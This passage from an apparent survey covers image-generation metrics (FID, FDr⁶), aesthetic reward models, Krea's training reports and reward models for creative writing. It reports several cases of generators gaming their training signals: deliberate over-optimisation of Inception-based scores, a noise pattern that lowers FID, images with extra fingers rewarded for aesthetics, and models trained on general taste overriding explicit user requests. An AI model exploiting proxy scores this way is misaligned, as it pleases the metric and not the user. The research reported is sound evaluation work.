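| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2 + Inception | 0.89 | 13.75 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP2 + Inception + MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photos | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Judged by FID alone, training on SigLIP2 gave much worse results, more than doubling the score. Yet Yang and colleagues found that the generators trained on newer features produced objects with better structure than the one trained on Inception, which had the lowest FID. Combining three networks kept FID low and gave the best results on the other two measures.

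Three of the six networks in FDr⁶ were also training targets for the combined version, which biases the score in its favor. On the other three, its average ratio fell 57%, from 11.79 to 5.10, compared with 69% across all six. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to networks not used in training.

The method also worked on larger generators. The three-network combination lowered the FID of the largest version of pMF from 2.29 to 0.77 and its FDr⁶ from 6.87 to 1.89.

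JiT, another family of generators, normally builds an image gradually from noise and runs its network up to 200 times per image. Forced to do it in one run, the medium-sized JiT produced nonsense, with an FID of about 292. Training on the distance turned JiT into a working one-step generator, but the choice of features mattered a lot. These are the results for the largest version:

| JiT-H | Network runs per image | FID | FDr⁶ |
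|---|---|---|---|
| Original | up to 200 | 1.97 | 7.66 |
| Trained on Inception | 1 | 0.72 | 10.18 |
| Trained on three networks | 1 | 0.75 | 2.65 |

The two trained versions have almost the same FID, but on the broader measure one is worse than the original and the other is much better. The three-network version shows that the loss of quality was avoidable, even with a single run.

Vashist and colleagues later used DINOv2 features to measure how far each image from the same generators was from the most similar real photo. For JiT-H, the average distance rose from 56.6 to 61.7 after training on Inception and fell to 52.8 after training on the three networks. This supports the ranking by FDr⁶ without relying on means and covariances, although it still relies on one network's features to measure similarity. A generator that copied its training photos would also get a perfect score.

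They also measured the reverse distance, from each real photo to the most similar generated image, to see whether the generators had stopped making some kinds of picture. With the three-network version, this distance barely changed for JiT-H and fell slightly for the largest pMF. The training apparently improved realism without a collapse in diversity, perhaps because the formula penalises a narrow spread, which a reward that scores each image separately does not do.

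### Pushing the scores too far

Yang and colleagues also over-optimised a generator, pMF-B, on purpose by training it on Inception-based scores with steps 100 times larger than usual. One of those scores was the Inception Score, which is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the set covers many classes.

The result had an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real validation photos. Its FID was 2.09, better than the original generator's 3.31. But the images had obvious defects and unnatural colours, and FDr⁶ rose from 13.70 to 50.66. The over-optimisation curve for reward models shows the same kind of failure, although no human preferences went into the score here.

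In an August follow-up, *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) exploited FID more directly. They left pMF-B unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The best pattern was plainly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They saw a milder version of the problem in ordinary training on Inception. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the smallest JiT's Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%.

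When Gao, Zhou and colleagues trained the smallest JiT for longer using three networks, FDr⁶ still worsened, from 5.53 to 7.70. FID also rose, from 1.00 to 1.71, even though it was one of the quantities the training was meant to lower, so some of the damage probably came from unstable training rather than from exploiting the score.

The proposed remedy is to add a fourth network that keeps changing during training. It learns to exaggerate the remaining differences between real and generated images, and the generator learns to remove them, much as in a generative adversarial network. On the three networks left out of training, the smallest JiT's average ratio fell from 8.45 to 6.03. Adding the same network without letting it change raised the ratio to 8.71, so the benefit came from the adaptation. The largest pMF improved much less, from 2.69 to 2.50.

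### What people preferred

Because all these results compare one automatic score with another, Yang and colleagues also collected 2,929 votes from 17 people. For each vote, a person saw two unlabelled grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, or called it a tie.

In one set of comparisons, voters preferred the trained generators to the originals in all three families tested. Each pair of grids started from the same random noise, which made the images easier to compare. In the other set, voters compared generated images with real photos. The largest pMF, trained on three networks, did best among the generators, but voters still preferred the photos.

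The votes are good evidence that the method improves images, because the voters were independent of the networks used in training. They don't show which features are best, because every trained generator in the study used the three-network combination. The claim that the generator with the lowest FID did not produce the best-looking images is based on sample images and the other automatic scores.

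### Why some flaws remain invisible

Yang and colleagues believe that some imperfections in the images go undetected even with all six networks, because every network discards information. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and these networks reduce it to between 1,024 and 2,048. What each network keeps depends on the task it was trained for. A network can recognise a dog without using the details of its paws, so two images that differ only in the paws may have nearly identical features. Adding networks helps only if one of them keeps the detail that the others discard.

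The formula can also hide a rare flaw, even when the features capture it. In the furriness example, suppose a flaw lowers the feature by 2. If every image had the flaw, the distance would rise by 4. If one image in 100 had it, the average would shift by only 0.02 and the distance would rise by about 0.0005, though a person who saw that image might notice the flaw immediately.

Averaging the six ratios hides further differences between the networks. The largest pMF model has an FDr⁶ of 1.89, but its individual ratios range from 0.35 for MAE to 5.77 for CLIP. Measured with three of the six networks, its images are closer to the training photos than real validation photos are. CLIP alone accounts for half of the total. Without it, the average would be 1.12, close to the value of 1 for real validation photos.

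Later researchers have used more networks. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) trained a generator using ten networks and tested it using fourteen, with a different distance formula. The generator scored 1.30, compared with about 2.05 for the best earlier generator. Fresh real photos would score about 1. Even a score of 1 would only mean that generated images and real photos were indistinguishable by that formula on those fourteen networks.

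### The choice of reference images

FID and similar metrics measure how close generated images are to a reference set chosen by the developer, which does not necessarily contain the most attractive images. According to *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026), using more computation per image can make images visibly sharper yet worsen FID on COCO, a collection of everyday photos.

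Yang and colleagues showed how much the reference data matters when they adapted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, to work in one step. They trained one version towards 3 million photographic images from the web and another towards 60,000 stylised images made by GPT-4o, using the same formula and three feature networks for both. In their samples, the first tended towards photorealism and the second took on the look of GPT-4o's illustrations. The developer's main decision about style was therefore which images and captions to use.

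## Aesthetic scores and the "AI look" in image generators

FID can't rank two pictures by attractiveness, so developers use an aesthetic scorer, a program that scores each image separately. A widely used one is LAION-Aesthetics, from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes very large collections of web images and captions.

LAION built it on CLIP, one of the feature networks described above, which turns each image into 768 numbers. It then took images that people had rated from 1 to 10, including photographs from an online contest and pictures made by earlier AI models, and fitted a small model that predicts the rating from the features. In essence, the prediction is a weighted sum:

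score = b + w1 x1 + w2 x2 + … + w768 x768

The x's are the image's features, and LAION chose the weights and the constant *b* to bring the predictions as close as possible to the ratings. If raters gave slightly higher marks to portraits with blurred backgrounds, the features associated with blur get positive weights. Any image with those features then gets a higher score, whether or not the blur suits it.

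The Human Preference Score (HPS) models, such as HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, learn from choices between two images instead of ratings, and take the prompt into account. Neither LAION-Aesthetics nor HPSv2.1 matched professional designers' choices much better than chance, but both have influenced much of image generation.

### One bias, applied twice

Developers can use an aesthetic score to filter training images or to reward the model in post-training. The later training stages of Stable Diffusion, an early open text-to-image model, used images filtered to those that LAION-Aesthetics had scored at about 5 or higher.

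A hypothetical example shows how bias compounds when the same score is used to filter training data and then as a reward. Suppose half of a pool of photos have blurred backgrounds, and people like the two halves equally, but the scorer rates the blurred ones half a point too high. The sharp photos average 5.0 and the blurred ones 5.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A developer who keeps only photos above 6.5 keeps 16% of the blurred ones and 7% of the sharp ones, so blurred photos make up 70% of the training set. If the developer then uses the same score as a reward, with a penalty weight λ of 0.25, the half-point advantage multiplies the odds of blur by about 7.4. The finished model blurs the background in about 95% of its pictures, although nobody asked for that.

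### Krea's diagnosis

Krea, which sells AI image tools, described such biases in summer 2025, when it released the model FLUX.1 Krea with the developer Black Forest Labs. Krea wanted to avoid what it called the "AI look": waxy skin, bright colours, soft textures and heavily blurred backgrounds. It found that LAION-Aesthetics favoured blurred backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images, as well as pictures of women. Krea still considered such scorers useful for removing bad images, but thought that using them to find the best ones built their biases into the model.

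It also blamed developers' focus on things that benchmarks could test, such as whether a model could show a horse riding an astronaut or a wine glass full to the brim. Meanwhile, the messier look and stylistic variety of early image models had suffered.

Krea's other objection was to averaging. It used the example of one person who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. Suppose they rate three pictures out of ten:

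| Picture | User A | User B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion photograph | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Minimalist drawing | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Soft, symmetrical compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A model trained to maximise the average rating produces the compromise picture, so both users get a picture they rate 6 when each could have had one they rate 9. If they found the compromise less tolerable and both rated it 4, the other two pictures would tie for the highest average.

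Collecting choices instead of ratings makes the compromise's lead much smaller but does not remove it. If the users choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their ratings as strengths, A picks the compromise over the photograph 5% of the time and B picks it 99% of the time. Together they pick it in 52% of comparisons, which puts its strength only 0.08 above either rival's. At λ = 0.01, even that small lead multiplies the compromise's odds against each rival by about 3,500.

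The average also doesn't reflect the value of variety. A model that made photographs and drawings at random would average 5, but a user who generated four pictures and kept the best would get a 9 in 15 out of 16 batches.

Krea reported that mixing different aesthetic tastes brought back the "AI look" it was trying to avoid. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) describes that look as simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and a narrower range of colour. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* adds that existing public preference datasets often introduced the same traits.

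Krea's remedy was to choose one taste deliberately. It fine-tuned a base model from Black Forest Labs on images that met its own standards, then continued training with preference data from its own team. Fewer than a million well-chosen images worked better than larger sets of mixed quality. Krea used this approach only for taste. It thought that more data from more people helped with text, anatomy and following the prompt, where an output can be right or wrong.

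Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* called the model "opinionated" and reported that it beat earlier open models and matched the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests. The announcement gives no figures, and pooling many people's preferences is an odd way to assess a model designed for a particular taste.

### Krea 2: scores only at the bottom of the scale

A year later Krea had trained a family of image models from scratch. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, June 2026) describes each stage of the training and where Krea used aesthetic judgements.

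For pretraining, in which the model learns from billions of captioned images, they wanted variety as well as quality. They argue that a filter based on aesthetic scores may discard an intentionally blurred photograph. An ugly image can also be useful if its caption is accurate, because the model learns what the fault looks like and a developer can later steer the model away from it.

They therefore use quality and aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor images, never to show the model high-scoring images more often. This is much safer. With the invented scorer from before, lowering the cut-off from 6.5 to 3 would keep 99% of the blurred photos and 98% of the sharp ones. Blurred photos would then make up 50.4% of the training set instead of 70%, even though the scorer is just as biased.

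The team does remove images that cause specific faults in the model's output, such as the flat-colour backgrounds and odd borders that an early version kept producing. For some of these filters, a large vision-language model labelled a sample of images for one pattern, and a small classifier trained on those labels checked the rest. Someone still had to decide that flat backgrounds were a fault, but a filter for one visible pattern is easier to inspect than a score for overall beauty.

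They also exclude AI-generated images from pretraining. In their experience, even a small share of these images biases the model's outputs and limits the quality it can reach, because synthetic images are easier to learn from than real ones. Such images could also pass on the biases of any aesthetic scorer used in training the model that made them. Krea had been less strict with FLUX.1 Krea, which it fine-tuned using images from its earlier model, Krea 1.

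Lee and colleagues use a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, which they call midtraining, and pick sources for it that cover a range of styles. They group similar images and sample across the groups, so that common subjects don't crowd out rare ones. To check coverage, they search the captions for about 5 million concepts taken from Wikipedia.

### Hand-picked images and in-house preferences

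Taste influenced the model most directly during supervised fine-tuning. The team hand-picked a small set of highly aesthetic images, organised by visual domain, and found that once they had enough images, quality mattered far more than quantity. This stage also reduced the excessive saturation and texture problems of earlier versions.

They fine-tuned a separate model for each domain and merged them into one. Merging helped less and less in later stages because the models' improvements began to conflict. This is a little like the problem of the two users, except that the team was combining models instead of ratings.

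Next, they trained the model on pairs of images, one preferred to the other, starting with a large synthetic set and then using a smaller set that people had judged. These judges all worked at Krea and knew the model's weaknesses. Outside raters might not notice a pattern that recurs in every tenth picture, but someone who sees the model's output every day would. The drawback is that a small group of people at one company decides what counts as better.

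Training on pairs caused a problem because direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method, can make the preferred image more likely relative to the rejected one while making both less likely. Suppose each image starts with a probability of 10%, and training reduces the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. This counts as success because the preferred image is now five times as likely as the rejected one, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to images that nobody compared.

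Lee and colleagues saw this happen with several mixtures of preference data. The model drifted from what it had learned in pretraining, and fine-grained visual noise appeared in its images. They changed the DPO formula and added a term to limit the drift. The failure resembles the one Gao and colleagues found with reward models, where optimisation pushes a generator towards outputs that the preference data never covered.

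### Four rewards, and why one was for fingers

The last stage is reinforcement learning with four rewards at once:

| Reward | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Aesthetics | A reward model's prediction of which images people prefer |
| Prompt following | Whether the image meets a list of requirements written for that prompt |
| Text rendering | Whether the requested words appear correctly |
| Artifacts and structure | Whether the image contains errors such as malformed limbs |

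For aesthetics, the team tried a Bradley-Terry reward model and a vision-language model that compares two images, and chose the Bradley-Terry model. The vision-language model could reason about the images, but it was prone to position bias and would also be slow. With eight images per prompt, for example, scoring each image takes eight evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair appears in both orders.

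For prompt following, they replaced a single overall mark with a rubric for each prompt. A request for "three red chairs beside a window at night" might become four checks: three chairs, all red, beside a window, at night. An attractive picture of two chairs would fail the first check, though it might have scored well on overall quality.

The team needed the artifact reward because optimising only for aesthetics and prompt following led the model to make images that looked good at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. People spotted these faults immediately, but general-purpose judge models often missed them.

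Suppose one picture of a pianist scores 0.9 for aesthetics and 1.0 for following the prompt, but the pianist has six fingers on one hand. Another picture shows normal hands and scores 0.8 and 1.0. If the reward is the sum of these scores, the first picture gets 1.9 and the second gets 1.8, so training makes pictures like the first more common. Extra fingers don't affect the reward, so even a slight gain in aesthetics outweighs any number of them. If the reward also includes an artifact score, with 0 for the first picture and 1 for the second, the second gets the higher reward, 2.8 to 1.9.

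A model can be technically correct and dull, as Krea complained earlier, but once Krea optimised hard for beauty, correct anatomy needed its own reward. Splitting quality into several rewards also means choosing how to weight them, as with Anthropic's four criteria for web pages. Lee and colleagues don't give their weights.

### Why the diversity reward had to stay on

People rarely write prompts as detailed as the captions in Krea 2's training data. Krea therefore trained a separate language model, the prompt expander, to turn a request such as "a cat on a roof" into a long description of the scene. Because the request doesn't mention lighting, colour or medium, the expander's description determines much of the picture's style.

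Krea first trained the expander on long captions paired with short, casual requests that another model had written from them. Then it used reinforcement learning. The expander writes several descriptions for each request, the image model generates an image from each description, and the training rewards good images and descriptions that stay faithful to the request.

This risks diversity collapse, because the expander can learn a single safe style that scores well and apply it to everything. To prevent this, the team added a reward for visual differences between the images in each group, measured with features from the network DINOv3. They tried gradually reducing the reward's weight, but the images quickly became similar once it was too small, so they kept the reward on throughout training.

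A small calculation suggests why it can't be temporary. Suppose the expander can choose between two styles that score 0.80 and 0.78, and it produces four images per request. Measure diversity as the share of the six possible pairs that differ in style. An even split has four such pairs (0.67), three of one style and one of the other has three (0.50), and four alike have none. The total reward is the average score plus the diversity weight times this share:

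| Weight on diversity | Two of each style | Three and one | Four alike | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.823 | 0.820 | 0.800 | Two of each |
| 0.02 | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.800 | Three and one |
| 0.005 | 0.793 | 0.798 | 0.800 | Four alike |

The difference in score between the styles is tiny, and a person might not agree with it, but it is present in every round of training. The model keeps producing varied styles only while the diversity reward outweighs that difference. Learning variety early in training isn't enough, because the other rewards keep pushing the model toward the top-scoring style.

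The diversity reward is also a proxy. It uses one network to measure how different images are, so a change of background colour might score as highly as a real change of style. The reward applies to the prompt expander, and none of the four rewards for the image model itself measures variety.

Krea also lets users express their taste by supplying reference pictures, mixing several styles and adjusting how strongly each one influences the result. According to Krea, they can also choose how much the images in a batch vary. In the example of the two users, a single reference picture would be enough to indicate whether the images should suit A or B.

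### How far to trust the account

Lee and colleagues describe their reasoning unusually fully but support little of it with numbers. They publish charts comparing some parts of the architecture, such as text encoders, but not the decisions about taste. They don't show how much the ban on AI-generated images helped, how many malformed hands the artifact reward prevented, or how varied the images were at different diversity weights.

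Krea cites the model's top-ten place on the text-to-image leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and its second place among independent labs. That ranking comes from public votes, so it reflects an average of many people's tastes. Krea also has a commercial interest in the account, because although the weights can be downloaded, the model's code page, *Krea 2* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026), offers commercial licences for sale.

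In October 2026 Krea released Krea 3, which, according to Krea, edits existing images for uses such as advertising and product photography and changes only what the user asks for. Its technical report, as summarised on Krea's *FLUX 3* page, is about fast, inexpensive image-to-image editing. An editing model can take much of its style from the input image, and a program can check whether the parts the user didn't ask to change stayed the same. Krea 2 has to produce images in some style even when the user specifies none, so its report remains the relevant one for the AI look.

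### When the user wants an ugly picture

All of this concerns requests that leave the style open. A harder test is a request for something most people would find unattractive. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* that training models on general taste makes them override such requests. Their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

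They took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for two to four "bad" qualities, such as clashing colours, gloomy light or a chaotic composition. Ten generators each made one image from every original caption and one from its rewritten version. The table shows the average HPSv3 scores of seven generators. The scorer received the original caption in both cases, so a low score in the fourth column means the generator did make less conventionally attractive pictures. The third column is the sum of two figures from the paper.

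| Generator | Extra training | Ordinary request | Request for unattractive image | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | None | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 13.0 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | Krea's own taste | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Same, trained on PickScore | PickScore, another preference scorer | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
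| Google's Nano Banana | Not published | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux hardly changed its style. A large judge model compared its two images and chose the one made from the rewritten prompt as the better match for that prompt only about 36% of the time. The judge agreed well with human raters (kappa 0.80), so this is fairly strong evidence that DanceFlux often ignored the request.

The result for PickScore is less clear. Training on it also made the "unattractive" images more attractive, but the judge didn't find significantly fewer successful images than with the original model. Those images may have been more polished while still showing most of what the prompt asked for. HPSv3 scores alone can't distinguish added polish from failure to follow the prompt.

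Guo and colleagues then ran each scorer on the rewritten prompt and both images, and checked whether it gave the higher score to the image that the judge model had chosen as the better match. HPSv3 did so in only 38% of pairs and HPSv2.1 in 57%. In one pair, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the dark, noisy image that the prompt described and 11.56 to the clean one that did not match it.

CLIP and BLIP, two older image-text matching models that were not trained on preferences, chose correctly in 91% and 97% of pairs. HPSv2.1 is based on CLIP, so the preference training probably weakened an ability CLIP already had. But PickScore, which is also based on CLIP and trained on preferences, chose correctly in 85% of pairs, about the same as GPT-5.

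A narrower test changed only the emotion on a face. Nano Banana generated a happy face, then edited it to look angry, frightened or sad. When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher than the happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. HPSv3 scored the correct face higher 32% of the time for fear and 44% for sadness. DanceFlux showed a similar bias as a generator. It usually generated happy faces correctly, but often produced neutral or cheerful ones when the prompt specified a negative emotion.

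### Munch's low score

HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while typical polished AI images score between 10 and 15. Guo and colleagues open with this example, but their other results show that the score isn't unusual for a painting. About 10,000 paintings from the art dataset LAPIS average 5.86, which would place them tenth of twelve on a 2025 leaderboard of image generators. The paper's conference poster, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026), reports a score of 1.73 for Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*, a far more cheerful scene, so Munch's subject can't be the main reason for his low score. HPSv3 seems to score paintings in general lower than the glossy images that generators make.

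The researchers also tested real photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure. For each of 2,928 photographs, they generated a clean image of the same subject from a prompt that left out the style, then scored both images against a prompt that asked for it. On average, HPSv3 rated the clean image 5.9 points higher, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. For imitations of damaged film and similar effects, the gap was 13.2 points. Part of the difference in scores may come from comparing real photographs with generated images, and scoring ordinary real photographs in the same way would show how much.

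HPSv3 may still succeed at its original task. Many people would probably choose a clean picture over a grainy one or over *The Scream*, and a scorer that predicts their choices should score the clean picture higher. Guo and colleagues accept this but object to using the prediction as a reward, because the training then treats a common preference as if it were what each user had asked for.

### Should a default please the majority?

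One objection is that most people want attractive pictures, so making those the default serves users best. The paper answers that a system shouldn't sacrifice the needs of a minority to please the majority. Some of the qualities in the experiment, such as low clarity, could also just be faults, but the paper argues that even blur can convey motion or mood.

The disagreement is limited, because Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably follow general preferences when the user hasn't specified anything. Their experiments concern explicit requests, which a default doesn't justify ignoring. The results also don't suggest that a developer must choose between serving general preferences and following explicit requests. On ordinary requests, Nano Banana scored about as well as Flux Dev and FLUX.1 Krea, and it still produced by far the largest change when the prompt asked for one.

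The reply is stronger as an argument about which problems to prioritize. A language model wrote the test prompts from a list of faults, and few people ask for a picture with broken-looking objects and warped perspective. The experiments didn't measure how often real users make such requests, so we can't tell from them how many people the problem affects. But requests for a sad face or a grainy photograph are surely more common, and the tests found problems with those too.

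It is also doubtful that the scorers represent the majority. Nearly 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. To take part, they had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. These rules help remove careless answers, but they also remove the pairs on which people's tastes differ. In TASTE, all five designers agreed on only 17% of pairs, so a filter that required unanimity would have removed the other 83%.

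Guo and colleagues also warn of "reversed alignment", in which users gradually adapt their taste to the model. Someone who asks for decay or grief and keeps receiving glossy pictures may conclude that good output looks glossy. On the poster, they add that such pictures could fill people's feeds, shape their preferences and so enter the next round of preference data. This is plausible, but their experiments measure models and scorers, not changes in people's taste.

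### Replacing one narrow taste with another

An opinionated model avoids the bland average, but the taste it reflects may be just as narrow. In the two-user example, a model that makes only fashion photographs scores 9 with A and 1 with B. The average is 5, lower than the 6 that the compromise scores with both. If a second model makes only minimalist drawings and each user finds the right model, both scores are 9. Krea's argument for choosing a taste is therefore strongest when people can choose among several models whose developers chose different tastes, and much weaker for a single model that serves everyone.

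FLUX.1 Krea responded to requests for unattractive images better than the other Flux models in the test, so training on one team's taste doesn't have to make a model ignore instructions. But Krea started from a version of Flux that had not yet gone through aesthetic training, and its own training was light. Guo and colleagues think these two facts may explain the result. The experiment also doesn't measure how much the model's pictures vary when the prompt doesn't specify a style, which is where a narrow taste would show most.

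In 2025 Krea defended an opinionated model, but in its later introduction to Krea 2, it says it wants its tools to be "unopinionated".

Users of the new model can control more of the look themselves through its range of styles and reference pictures. When they don't, the style still comes largely from images that Krea's team picked by hand and preferences that its staff recorded.

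## Scoring and rewarding creative writing

A person can choose between two posters in seconds, but comparing two short stories takes several minutes of reading, so new votes on fiction are slow to collect. Researchers have therefore looked for judgments people had already made for other reasons, such as upvotes on a forum or an editor's corrections. Where neither exists, they usually use a judge model.

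### Upvotes on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, one user posts a premise and others reply with short stories, which readers can upvote. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories that answer the same premise and treats the one with more upvotes as better. It uses 2,480 pairs from 2023 onwards for testing and 43,827 older pairs for training.

Raw upvotes favour early stories, which have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the winner appeared after the loser. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and the gap between them had to be at least 25%. Longer stories still won 65% of the pairs, so the researchers dropped pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. The filtering helped even though it left less data. A small reward model trained on a far larger set without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy. Without the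 length correction, it levelled off at 70% and usually preferred the longer story.

The best judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner in 73% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 did so in 70%, and small open models were modestly better than chance. A Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the older pairs, reached 78%. A different kind of reward model, which names the winner directly, did equally well, but its accuracy fell to 72% when it had to write out its reasoning first.

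The 78% can't be compared with a human ceiling, because Reddit publishes vote totals rather than individual votes, so nobody can calculate how often two readers agreed. An upvote also isn't really a comparison, because the reader may never have opened the other story. The researchers read 50 pairs themselves and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while losers tended to be dry or confusing. Grammatical mistakes seldom decided which story won. A model trained on these votes therefore learns what is popular on one forum, whose users are disproportionately male and educated.

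The reward model also has to work on stories written by models, since developers would use it to score those. For each of 40 premises, Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o and had the reward model pick the best and the worst. Of 46 crowd workers, 10 to 13 judged each pair. They chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task. But each pair came from the two extremes of 64 stories, and if workers chose the lowest-ranked story that often, the order of the stories in between can't mean much.

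### Corrections by trained writers

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used edits instead of votes to train reward models. An earlier project had asked trained writers to improve 1,282 paragraphs written by language models, and they made about eight edits per paragraph, removing clichés, ornate phrasing and unnecessary explanations. Each paragraph has a score from 1 to 10 before and after editing, and the edited version counts as the better one. The researchers trained the models on 1,000 of these paragraphs and tested them on 4,729 judgements from five datasets.

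The table shows how often four systems picked the preferred text. The AI detector is Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. In this test, it picked the text it rated more likely to be written by a human.

| What the pairs contain | Judged by | Pairs | GPT-4o | o3 | AI detector | Trained on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI texts | Experts | 1,120 | 7.5% | 67.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
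| Longer stories | Experts | 144 | 56.2% | 85.4% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
| AI paragraphs and expert edits | Experts | 1,206 | 37.8% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Two human texts | Experts | 300 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 67.3% |
| Chatbot answers | Crowd | 1,959 | 55.4% | 59.6% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Average of the five | | 4,729 | 40.9% | 64.3% | 65.0% | 74.3% |

The first row exaggerates the trained model's lead. The detector scores 100% there, so the preferred text must always have been the human one, and a system could get full marks by recognising machine prose without judging quality. Without that row, the trained model averages 67.9%, o3 63.5% and GPT-4o 49.3%.

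The last row matters more for choosing a reward. A model that learned about good writing from trained writers predicted the general public's votes no better than chance.

Nine professional writers then evaluated the trained reward model on new material. For each of 100 drafts, a language model generated 20 edited versions and the reward model scored them. Three writers ranked the draft, a random edit and the top-scoring edit. The top-scoring edit had the best average rank, at 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. When the scores of two versions differed by half a point or less, a writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, but this rose to 80% when they differed by more than three points. A developer could therefore ignore small score gaps instead of training on them.

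In a further analysis, the researchers added 100 paragraphs by five prizewinning authors to the training data, each scored 10, and 80 by students or graduates of Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, each scored 7.5. The retrained model gave a median score of 8.9 to excerpts from 50 prizewinning authors and between 4.8 and 6.6 to text that language models wrote from short prompts. Most of the 50 authors were not in its training data, so it had learned something general. But the researchers based the added paragraphs' scores on the writers' standing rather than readers' ratings, so the model may partly have learned to recognise prestige.

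### What judge models like to read

A judge model with a rubric is much cheaper than either method. *LLM Review* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o to score science-fiction stories from 0 to 5 on five aspects, including speculative logic and depth of character.

Whether such marks can be trusted depends on the question. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared a judge model with people on 100 stories. The people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time. That is excellent agreement, but the questions covered whether the story followed the prompt, whether it was complete, whether it contained comments about itself, and what its genre, style and tone were, not how good it was.

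When researchers do ask that, the results are much worse. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated stories by humans and by models on 11 dimensions of creativity and found them about equal. The only significant differences, in authenticity and elaboration, favoured the models. The judge model strongly preferred the machine stories and gave all of them full marks on several dimensions, including originality, value and overall creativity. Such scores are biased, and they are useless as a reward because they don't distinguish one machine story from another.

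Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, took a plain text in which a man walks down a street in the rain and wrote increasingly far-fetched variations of it. According to The News, OpenAI's GPT models then marked them out of ten for literary quality. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that the models consistently gave higher marks to what Heilig calls "pseudo-literary" nonsense, even with their reasoning features turned on.

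One could object that Heilig decided what counts as nonsense, and that some readers enjoy surreal prose. The editing data is less open to this objection. In the third row of the table above, GPT-4o and o3 agreed with the experts on only 38% and 41% of pairs, so more often than not they preferred the version that a trained writer had found worse. In an example from Chakrabarty and colleagues, a model compares a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in 2022, with a machine-written version of the same scene. It chooses the machine's version and praises its "emotional depth". These models have probably learned that dense imagery and explicitly stated feelings tend to appear in writing that people call literary, and they reward those features wherever they appear. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, but Heilig's results and the inflated creativity scores are from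 2026.

### Training a model on a style rubric

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used rubric scores of this kind as a training reward. The team, which includes researchers from the Chinese company Ant Group, assembled more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, by models or by both. One describes a style called "plain narrative":

| Criterion | What the judge looks for |
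|---|---|
| Voice and tone | Calm acceptance of life and death; concrete physical detail; strong feelings expressed with restraint |
| Content | Insights that come from experience, not lecturing; respect for ordinary life |
| Language | Short, plain sentences; specific sensory details; a natural rhythm |

A judge model scores the writing from 1 to 5 on each criterion and gives a written reason for each score. The rubric also requires the judge to treat any hint of artificiality as a serious failure and to penalise clichés.

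The simplest way to combine the points is a weighted sum, but the total can hide a low score. Suppose one story gets 5, 5 and 2, and another gets 4, 4 and 4. With equal weights both total 12, although the first has a real problem with its language. Huang and colleagues therefore add several adjustments. One makes extra points count for less once a criterion already scores well. If points above 4 counted for nothing, the first story would drop to 10 and the second would stay at 12. Another is a veto, which cuts the whole reward to zero if the story fails a critical test. They can also give credit for combinations of criteria and widen the differences between high scores, which otherwise bunch together.

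Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a different solution from exam design. Their model assumes that a text of quality *q* meets a criterion with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a (q − b)))

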